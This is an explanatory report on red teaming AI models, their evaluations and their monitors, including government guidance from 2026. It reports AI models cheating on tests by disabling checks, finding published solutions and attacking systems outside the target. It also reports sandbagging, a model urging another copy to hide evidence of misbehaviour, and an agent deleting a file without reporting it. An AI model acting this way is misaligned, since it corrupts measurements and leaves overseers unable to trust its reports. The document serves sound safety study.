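# Red teaming AI evaluations and monitoring: what governments ask for and what it can find

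## What red teaming is, and how AI systems are tested and monitored

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before they cause harm. The red team is the people who carry out the attack and any programs they run. Armies used the method first, and computer security specialists adopted it from them. AI companies and governments now use it on AI models, which are the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also use it on agents, which are models that can use tools and work through many steps toward a goal.

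Much of what developers know about how such systems behave comes from evaluations and monitoring. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A monitor is a person, a program or a second AI model that reviews a system's actions while the system is running and flags what looks wrong. Evaluations and monitors also have weaknesses, and a red team can attack them just as it attacks a model.

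### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming began as a military exercise in which some of an army's own people play the enemy so that commanders can see where a plan fails. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, instead credit the US military of the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union.

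Red teaming of computer systems dates back to at least 1971, when the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system, according to The CyberWire's *First principles red team blue team operations* (2020). Majumdar and colleagues start their history later, with the US National Security Agency in the 1980s. Anderson's 1972 report set out a method that security testers still follow. AI testers are now borrowing other practices from security teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends two of them: imitating realistic adversaries and agreeing on formal rules of engagement, which state in writing what a red team may touch, when it must stop and whom it must tell.

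Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. At first it looked mainly for conventional security holes and for inputs that fooled older machine-learning models, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Then ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year "red teaming" was a public event. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, about 2,200 people took turns trying to make models from leading developers misbehave. Each had 50 minutes and up to 21 tasks, according to Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*. The term had drifted by then. Coaxing a chatbot into a bad answer has more in common with stress-testing software than with simulating a break-in, a point that CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* credits to several experts.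 (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

### The 2023 definition and its fate

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), signed on 30 October 2023, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, the testing often takes place in a controlled environment and with the developer, and dedicated teams using adversarial methods do most of it. The flaws include harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, observed that this was much broader than the term's usage in security, because the flaws need not concern security and, strictly speaking, nobody has to attack anything.

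President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed another order, which set up a process for undoing what agencies had done under the revoked one, as Route Fifty reported in *Trump signs AI executive order* (2025). A June 2026 order brought back some federal testing but relies on companies to volunteer, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

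The term "red teaming" was used loosely even while the 2023 order was in force. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed industry cases and the research literature and warned that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". The older, narrower sense, in which someone has to play an adversary, is more useful because without that requirement the term covers nearly any test. Even the narrower sense is not clear-cut, since Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

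### Red teaming and neighbouring kinds of testing

Four other practices often go by the same name or sit close to it. They come apart on three questions.

| Practice | Who attacks | What the organiser fixes in advance | What counts as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | A team playing an adversary | The adversary's goal and abilities, and the rules of engagement; the method stays open | A weakness, with a record of how the team reached it |
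| Benchmarking | Nobody | The tasks and the scoring | A score that allows comparison between models |
| Penetration testing | Security specialists | The target, and limits on time, resources and skills | Flaws that an intruder could exploit |
| Auditing | Usually nobody | The standard or claim to check | A judgement on whether the owner meets it |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who wants to take part | Which flaws qualify, and the reward | A report that the owner accepts |

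Benchmarks are the method least like red teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a safety benchmark measures kinds of harm that were already recognized when it was written. When newer models seemed more persuasive than older chatbots, Microsoft's red team had to work out what the harm might be before anyone could measure it. *Reality Check* (2025) similarly contrasts static benchmarks with red teaming, which can simulate real use. However, two red teams with different people and ideas don't produce comparable findings, whereas two models that answer the same 500 benchmark questions get comparable scores. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) treats being able to say that one system was red-teamed better than another as a goal not yet reached.

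Penetration testing is the practice closest to red teaming. NIST, the US national standards institute, describes it in its glossary entry *penetration testing* as assessors trying to defeat a system's security features under specific constraints. These include time, resources and skills, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. A red team exercise has a wider target, which NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's mission under realistic conditions. The matching security control, which ATO Pathways' *CA-8.2* reproduces, also covers the organisation's ability to defend itself, so the exercise tests whether the defenders notice the attack. This is the part of red teaming that is relevant to monitoring, but it largely disappeared when red teaming came to mean prompting a chatbot.

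An auditor checks a claim and usually leaves attacking the system to others. An audit needs independence above all, and Ee and colleagues list where it can be lost: who selects and pays the auditor, who sets the scope and methods, who grants access, and who decides what to report. Bug bounty volunteers are independent, but they choose where to look, so coverage isn't guaranteed and a component with no reports may be one that nobody examined. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists a channel for such outside reports separately from evaluation and red teaming, and lists misuse monitoring as another separate item.

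Real exercises mix these types. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI paid 50 outside experts about $100 an hour to probe the model for 10 to 40 hours each, which Ee and colleagues class as third-party stress testing. They reserve "adversary simulation" for exercises such as one at RAND, a research institute, in which 14 cells of three researchers planned biological attacks. Some cells used an AI model and others had only the internet, and experts then compared the plans. The exercise simulated adversaries, but it measured how much a model helps an attacker, which makes it a capability evaluation as well. CSET's 2025 account describes the line between the two as unclear.

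### One evaluation, from task to published number

In an example evaluation from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent must fix a program that lets people log in with an empty password.

A designer first writes the instruction and decides what counts as success, such as certain software tests now passing. The instruction may not match the success criterion. METR, an independent evaluator, found tasks in its own benchmark that told models to reach a stated score but were graded on exceeding it, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. When a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic's engineers first suspect a flaw in the task.

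The testing harness, meaning the tools, controls and infrastructure that run, constrain and record the model during the test, can greatly affect the score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, changing the software that operates the agent moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The connection to the model also affects the score. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. If a busy server rejects a request and the evaluator counts that as a wrong answer, the score partly reflects how busy the server was.

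The agent then reads files, edits code and runs tests. Each attempt should start from a clean copy, but in some of Anthropic's internal evaluations Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier attempts. An agent with web access may find the answers online. Chance can also affect scores. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model on a 198-question science test, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the test has too few questions to show whether that difference was due to chance.

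The run produces a transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs, visible reasoning and actions. The transcript is distinct from the outcome, since an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A scorer who relies on the closing message will then credit work that never happened. A gap in the transcript is worse, because later readers can't recover the missing information.

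A program, a second AI model or a person scores each evaluation. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for agents. A researcher found that the scorer was rejecting "96.12" because it did not exactly match "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed these problems and gave the agent less restrictive software to work with, so not all of the gain came from better scoring. Scoring errors can also inflate a result, when a model satisfies the scorer without solving the problem.

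Reviewers are supposed to catch such things by reading transcripts, and Anthropic's stated rule is to distrust a score until someone has read them. But reading is slow, reviewers tire, and a sample can easily miss a rare event.

Last, someone chooses which of several figures to publish for the same agent. If the agent repairs the program in 75% of attempts, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Someone also chooses which problems go into the average. For two of its models, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of infrastructure trouble.

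How much an error matters depends on its direction. A score that is too low on a coding test wastes some of a product team's time. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a score that is too low could lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards against giving harmful help.

### One action, from agent to human decision

Suppose a company deploys the same coding agent, and the agent starts copying customer records to an outside address.

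A monitor can only assess actions that appear in a log, so it misses anything the agent does through a tool that keeps no record. Even with a complete log, the monitor may misjudge an action if it considers too little context. Copying a file is ordinary, for example, and only the earlier steps show whose file it is and where it is going. The monitor then scores how suspicious the action is and compares the score with a threshold that someone chose.

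Choosing the threshold for an alert is hard because bad actions are rare. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 10 of 100,000 actions a day are bad. The monitor catches 9 of the 10, a miss rate of 10%, and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless actions. Staff then receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 9 are real. Raising the threshold would remove most of the false alarms, but the monitor would probably also miss some of the 9 bad actions it now catches.

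The alert still has to reach someone with the time to read it and the authority to stop the agent. That person may dismiss it as another false alarm, or may make the right decision too late, if the agent keeps working during the review and the records are already gone. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) sensibly gives "Monitor" and "Respond" separate chapters, since an organisation can be good at monitoring and bad at responding.

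According to Anthropic's comparison of methods, production data come without ground truth, meaning a known right answer to grade against. This is a further problem for live monitoring that evaluations mostly avoid. A company can count its false alarms because people look at alerts, but it cannot count the bad actions that nobody flagged, so it does not learn its miss rate from ordinary operation. To measure that rate, a red team has to stage bad actions and check whether the monitoring catches them.

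### Why one red team may examine the model, the test and the monitor

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a benchmark to measure the most its models could do in a cyberattack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that during the test the models got into Hugging Face, an outside platform that AI researchers use. A red team that examined only the models might have learned that they were good at hacking, but it would have had to examine the harness to learn whether the test could contain them.

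The model, test and monitor also share parts. The same log may supply transcripts to a scorer and to the monitor, and a company may use one AI model both to grade evaluations and to review live actions. The evaluation and the monitor then both miss whatever the shared part misses. Anthropic compares its layers of checking to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another, but that works only if the holes are in different places. Ee and colleagues cite as a warning the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. If three teams each checked one layer, they could all report accurately and still miss a fault that affects every layer. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask, while a system is still being designed, whether its oversight would survive various failures.

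One reason to hesitate is that testers have little time, which CSET's 2025 account accepts as a fair explanation for why most exercises stick to a single model. The skills also differ. Someone who is good at tricking a chatbot may know little about sampling error or how an alert queue works, so a team that tests models, evaluations and monitoring together needs people with different skills. The team also needs some independence from the people whose work it attacks, because a red team that takes its scope from an evaluation's designers will tend to search where they have already looked.

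## Three things that can be bypassed: safeguards, evaluations and monitoring

A red team that finds a fault has to say whether it is in the model, its test or its monitor, because different people repair each one. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a trained refusal or an output filter. A safeguard bypass is a way to get behaviour that the safeguard exists to prevent. An evaluation bypass is a way for an evaluation's result to misstate what the evaluators meant to measure. A monitoring bypass is a way for a monitor to miss behaviour it should flag, or for nobody to act on the flag.

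Persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent is a safeguard bypass. It is also an evaluation bypass if the developer had tested for this kind of request and concluded that nobody could persuade the model to answer. If the developer's monitor let the conversation through, or raised an alert that nobody acted on, it is a monitoring bypass too. Any of these can happen without the others. The cause can be an intruder, the model itself or a mistake by whoever built the system.

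### Safeguard bypass

Safeguards usually fail because an outside attacker wants help that the developer has decided the model should not give. Others fail because of design errors. A developer might add a filter to its chat product but forget a second product that runs the same model, so that a user of the second product gets a harmful answer without trying to bypass the filter. The model is rarely the cause, since somebody normally has to ask for the help.

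A model's answer shows whether its safeguards failed, provided that whoever judges it knows enough to tell real help from confident nonsense. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and pays people to attack them, publishes counts of safeguard failures in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In its chemical-weapons test, a single attempt broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% of the time. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%.

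An attacker can try again, so even rates as low as those can lead to a break. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had an equal and independent chance, 100 messages would give a 94% chance of at least one break. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, produced one, and participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average. Many probably sent far fewer than that, and skill probably explains much of the remaining difference. The average rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a determined expert could do, and the safeguard matters most against an expert who could get real help with a weapon.

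### Evaluation results that are too high

An evaluation can credit a model with ability it did not show. This can happen without any misbehaviour, if the scorer is faulty or people outside the evaluation post the answers online. It can also happen because the model cheats.

In late 2025 the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, which went by the name CAISI until 2026, published the results of a search through its old transcripts for cheating. According to Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the designers built it, "in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide cheating into two categories:

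- **Solution contamination** means that the model gets hold of information that gives the answer away. Some agents found published walkthroughs of the puzzle they were supposed to solve. Others looked up a later version of a program, in which someone had already fixed the bug.
- **Grader gaming** means that the model satisfies the automated scorer without doing the task. One model had to repair code that was failing a check, and it disabled the check. On a security test, several models knocked a server offline by crude means when the task was to exploit one particular flaw, and the scorer registered only that the server had gone down.

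Solution contamination happens during the test, unlike the better-known problem of test questions in a model's training data, so it can affect a benchmark that is newer than the model.

The rates CAISI found were small. Successful contamination appeared in 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions in which the solver has to find a hidden string, or "flag". On SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, 0.1% of logs showed successful contamination and 0.2% showed successful grader gaming. The highest rate was 4.8%, for grader gaming on an internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. People checked every success that the search tool reported, but the tool may have missed others, so these rates are lower bounds. Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for flag guessing had tried it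 at least once on Cybench, and no guess worked. On CVE-Bench, different models found the same loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks themselves needed repair.

Later work found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web search and ran them on 23 Cybench tasks of medium difficulty. With no rule against cheating, 78 of the 210 passes involved it. That is about 15% of all 506 runs, compared with CAISI's 0.3% of logs. The models were newer, the web tools were easier to reach, and the researchers used a broader list of forbidden behaviour. They recommend reporting a "solve rate", which counts only passes with no sign of cheating, beside the ordinary pass rate. Without a rule against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5% and the average solve rate was 26.1%.

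They attribute all of that gap to cheating, which seems too strong. A run counts as a cheated pass if it contains any sign of cheating, even if the model would have solved the task anyway. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 tasks, only 8 of them with no sign of cheating. When the instructions forbade cheating, it passed 20, all with no sign of cheating. So the model could do most of these tasks legitimately but had often cheated anyway. The 8 clean passes from the runs without the rule were therefore a worse guide to its ability than the total of 19, even though that total included passes with cheating.

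### Cheating in the UK government's cyber tests

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking an action that is out of scope for the task, or that the rules explicitly forbid, to reach the goal in a way the task should not allow. Calling an action cheating does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

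The study, which came out in July 2026, covered cyber tests in which a model has to find a flag inside a simulated network or program. The tasks call for hacking, but only within limits. AISI tested five models, with 475 runs each according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and did not prompt any of them to cheat. All five did in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates from AISI's chart:

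| Model | Developer | Runs with detected cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The top figure represents 67 runs. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly two and a half to three percentage points either way, even if the runs were independent. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. The OpenAI models mostly cheated by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not the target, while the Anthropic models more often got round the restrictions of their test environment.

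AISI used an AI model to review the runs, since there were too many to analyse by hand. This automated reviewer labelled whole runs and single actions. The researchers revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much it missed. AISI presents the rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may still have missed some cases, but this holds only if few false alarms remain, since those raise the rates. If the reviewer missed a fifth of the runs with cheating, for instance, GPT-5.4's true rate would be nearly 18%. The test cannot measure how often the reviewer misses the kinds of cheating that people overlook, because it used only examples that people had found.

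When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Often a model described the action accurately but said the rules allowed it, which AISI thinks may sometimes be an honest misunderstanding. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, helped only in part. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because that model decides when to write any. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. AISI left the other two OpenAI models out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. In some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Admissions and revealing reasoning are therefore useful evidence of cheating, but their absence is very weak evidence that a model stayed within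 the rules.

A cheating rate of 14% does not mean that 14% of AISI's published successes are false, because many attempts fail and AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. As far as AISI knows, the results it reports include no cheating. But it worries that outside evaluators under pressure to keep up with releases may not have enough time to do the same checks.

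AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. Newer results from Gray Swan's test of cheating fit that view. Among models released in November 2026, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's figures aren't comparable with AISI's, because Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios built around ordinary work. In one, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

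### How cheating changed one model's time horizon

METR (2026) could not reliably estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. On METR's usual harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model up to then, and the time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating runs.

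| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Estimates from the same runs differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheated runs are counted. Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and the Cybench results for Claude Opus 4.8 show how wrong that can be. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which made the interval extremely wide.

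METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It based its judgement about risk on evidence from outside the test, concluding from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that OpenAI's model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.

An inflated score does the most harm when people then trust the model with work they can't easily check. AISI gives AI safety research as an example, along with cyber operations and military decisions, where a wrong action can have very serious consequences.

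### Evaluation results that are too low

A score can also understate what a model can do. The model causes the shortfall itself when it sandbags, which means performing below its ability. The shortfall can also come from weak elicitation, where the test's design fails to bring out the model's full ability, perhaps because the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time. Both can produce the same score. Evidence for either has to come from a comparison in which the same model does better under other conditions, and even then someone has to work out why it did better.

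A model may also try to game a test and fail. Apollo, another outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging. Forkast reports that in one of these assessments the model tried to work out what the evaluators wanted, but in about 70% of the relevant samples it was completely wrong about what they were measuring, which made its strategy useless. If a model reasons about how to influence its score, evaluators have grounds to investigate, but they still have to show that the score changed.

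Instructions can weaken elicitation. When Kouremetis and colleagues replaced a plain rule against cheating with a stern warning that monitors were watching and that violations meant automatic failure, Claude Opus 4.8's clean solves dropped from 20 to 14. The drop may be due to chance, since each model tried each task only once under each set of instructions, and clean solves across all models held steady. The comparison would be worth repeating before anyone adopts the sterner wording as standard.

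To avoid weak elicitation in its cyber tests, AISI gets developers' permission to switch off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, and it allows internet access, since a capable human attacker would have that too. Switching off a filter with its owner's agreement is not a safeguard bypass, but it means the result describes the underlying model and not the product that the public can use. Internet access also lets a model look up answers or reach systems outside the test. An evaluator who wants to avoid scores that are too low therefore has to accept more risk of scores that are too high, or do more checking.

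Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It differs from sandbagging because a model can recognise a test and still perform as well as it can, and because awareness can affect tests of behaviour as well as tests of ability. Anthropic cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation, and OpenAI lists awareness as one of the limits on what its alignment tests show.

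### Monitoring bypass

An outside attacker can cause a monitoring bypass by making a harmful request look ordinary, a model can cause one by hiding what it did, and a designer can cause one by leaving a tool out of the logs. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one advanced agent monitors another, reviewing that agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system, and its testing before release indicates that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening.

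Design errors in monitoring can be mundane. While building their review process, Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI reviewer did well on short transcripts but missed signs of cheating deep inside transcripts of more than 100 messages. Their average transcript had about 111 messages, so a team that tested the reviewer only on short examples would have overestimated it. They added a simple text search as a second check and had people resolve disagreements between the two.

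There is also evidence that a model tried to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from the fact that these attempts came to light, because monitoring that catches crude misbehaviour would probably catch more worrying tendencies too. But METR added that it might become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

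A drop in flags can mean that a model misbehaved less or that the monitor missed more. OpenAI reports that when it replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. To use invented numbers, if the older model took 100 bad actions and the monitor caught 90, a count of 45 for the newer model could mean that it took 50 bad actions and the monitor still caught 90% of them, or that it took 100 and the monitor caught only 45%. OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured the newer model, so the first explanation may well be right, but only a test with staged bad actions could confirm it.

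A monitoring bypass does damage only indirectly, by letting other damage continue and by leaving a clean record that people may later cite as evidence of safety.

### Four hard cases

**Whether a web search that no rule forbids counts as cheating depends on the definition.** In the first condition of the Cybench study, models could use any tool, including web search. Kouremetis and colleagues still counted searching for the puzzle's published solution as cheating, but not searching for general techniques. CAISI had the same problem when it gave agents internet access to install the software they needed, and some used it to read the finished repair. This is cheating under CAISI's definition because it spoils the measurement. Under AISI's definition, it depends on whether the search was out of scope, which is arguable when nobody wrote the scope down.

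An evaluation bypass is easier to identify. If the score is meant to reflect hacking skill and the model copied the answer, the score is too high, whatever the model understood about the rules. The designers are at least partly at fault. Stating the rule reduced attempts to cheat from 33.0% of tasks to 18.6%, and the stern warning reduced them to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating was therefore probably a reasonable reading of vague instructions, but the attempts that continued under an explicit ban are harder to excuse.

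AISI once misconfigured a cyber test so that it had no solution. The model under test kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

The evaluation bypass here began with a fault in the task's set-up, before the model did anything. A failing score would have wrongly recorded a lack of skill, and the model could only have passed by cheating. Its attempt was cheating under AISI's definition, because AISI's own systems were never part of the target. The model did not bypass monitoring, since the alert worked. A report that mentioned only the model's behaviour would leave the broken task in place for the next model.

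**A model that behaves better because it suspects a test** bypasses the evaluation if the evaluators wanted to know how it behaves in ordinary use, because the result makes it look safer than it is. Neither AISI's definition of cheating nor CAISI's fits this case comfortably, because the model breaks no rule and takes no bad action. If the model suspects a test but would have behaved just as well anyway, the result is accurate. The evaluator sees the same good behaviour in both cases, which makes them hard to tell apart.

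Monitoring can be bypassed even when the monitor flags a bad action, if nobody reads the alert. A test that measured only the monitor's miss rate would count this as a success. If a monitor flags 90% of bad actions and staff deal with 80% of those flags in time, the company stops 72% of the bad actions, and better detection alone could not raise that above 80%. Staff did respond to an alert on 28 July 2026, when AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems and they discovered an incident as a result.

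Reading the alert may not be enough where agents work in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, many of which could see one another's submissions. After an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that rejects the bad submission but leaves it where other agents can see it has not stopped the behaviour.

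## What government security guidance asks of red teams

In October 2026 three US agencies asked AI developers to have both people and AI systems attack the controls around an AI agent before relying on those controls. The request is brief, but it specifies the target. Other guidance from 2025 and 2026 on similar systems is often vaguer. An agency may recommend "regular red teaming" without saying what to attack, or ask for similar tests under another name.

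Nearly all of this guidance is advice, even where it is worded as an order, though the same is not true of statutes and signed commitments. A security manager who wants to follow the advice needs to know what the red team should attack, who should do it and when, how much access the team should get, and who should be told the findings. The manager also needs to know whether the guidance covers only the model or also the tests and monitors around it.

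### Testing environments

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. The guidance is for organisations that measure what a model can do in a cyberattack or that are building models into their own defences. It covers the environments where tests run, but not production environments, where agents do a company's real work. It focuses on higher-risk testing, in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have weakened the model's safeguards to see everything it can do.

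Tests of this kind had already gone wrong. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents went outside their task and "took sustained action against real people". AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened security before resuming most of its testing.

ASD defines a testing harness as the controls, tooling, monitoring, workflows and supporting infrastructure that testers use to manage, constrain, observe and evaluate what an agent does. A red team could use this definition as a list of targets. It covers the monitor that watches the run and the procedures staff follow when the monitor raises an alert. It arguably also covers the scorer, because testers use the harness to evaluate the agent.

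The guidance has a narrower purpose than the definition, however. ASD wants organisations to contain unexpected or unauthorised activity, but a scorer can be badly wrong without anything escaping. The CORE-Bench scorer that rejected "96.12" for having too few decimal places posed no threat to network security. An organisation could follow all of ASD's advice and still get wrong scores from a secure test.

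The word "harness" can also be ambiguous, so a contract to "red-team the harness" could mean either of two things. A testing harness restrains an agent and records what it does. In a separate update on "AI model harnesses", ASD uses the word for software around a model that helps an agent get more done by planning, calling tools, checking output and coordinating several agents.

ASD recommends four key actions:

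- Work out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, which security specialists call threat modelling.
- Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.
- Test emergency shutdown procedures, and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and use the lessons of incidents and evaluations to improve later tests.

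None of the four mentions red teaming, though threat modelling and shutdown testing come close. Red teams use threat modelling to plan an exercise, but they then have to try what the plan describes. A shutdown test can also be an exercise, but in the easy version there is no adversary, and an operator presses the button when nothing is wrong and the agent stops. A red team would also want to know whether the operator finds out in time that the agent needs to be shut down.

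ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to manage risk. The Cybench results from the previous section support the warning, since a plain rule against cheating prevented fewer than half of the attempts.

### Controls and monitors

The American request comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The NSA is the US electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian agency for cyber security. The agencies use "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people write "AI". They set out ten voluntary practices, grouped under preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that they particularly concern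 unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

In practice 1.9, the agencies tell these organisations to "test and red-team SI control measures", using humans and AI systems, before deploying the measures. The red team therefore tests the equipment and rules that constrain the agent. The definitions section has no entry for "control measures", but the neighbouring items show what the agencies mean. The agencies ask developers to limit an agent's access to what its task requires, to use infrastructure once and then discard it where possible, and to send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They also ask for a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, and for particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or run a model without monitoring. A red team could check whether each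 of these measures works.

The adversary here is the agent. Practice 1.8 tells developers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so a red team has to consider what a capable agent would try from inside the test. In the usual chatbot exercise, the red team instead plays a member of the public who wants harmful help.

The agencies' definition of an incident follows the same idea. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures that an operator uses to set a task's scope or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an outsider hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it isn't the primary cause of a control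 incident. It may well be an ordinary cyber security incident.

If a red team orders an agent to interfere with a monitor and the agent succeeds, the exercise has exposed a weak control, but there was no control incident because the agent did what it was told. If the agent then attacks a neighbouring server that nobody had mentioned, that would be a control incident, provided the action was significant, even during an authorised exercise. An organisation that counts incidents will need to record control incidents separately from the weak controls that exercises expose.

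The definition also overlaps with cheating. It covers "explicit or implicit policies", so an agent that looks up a puzzle's solution may have breached a policy even if nobody wrote the rule down. This partly settles the argument about web searches in the previous section. But the action also has to be significant, and a single search for an answer may not be. Practice 2.1 is for organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores, while the agencies list severity scoring as future work. A wrong score caused only by a broken scorer falls outside the definition, because no agent took an action.

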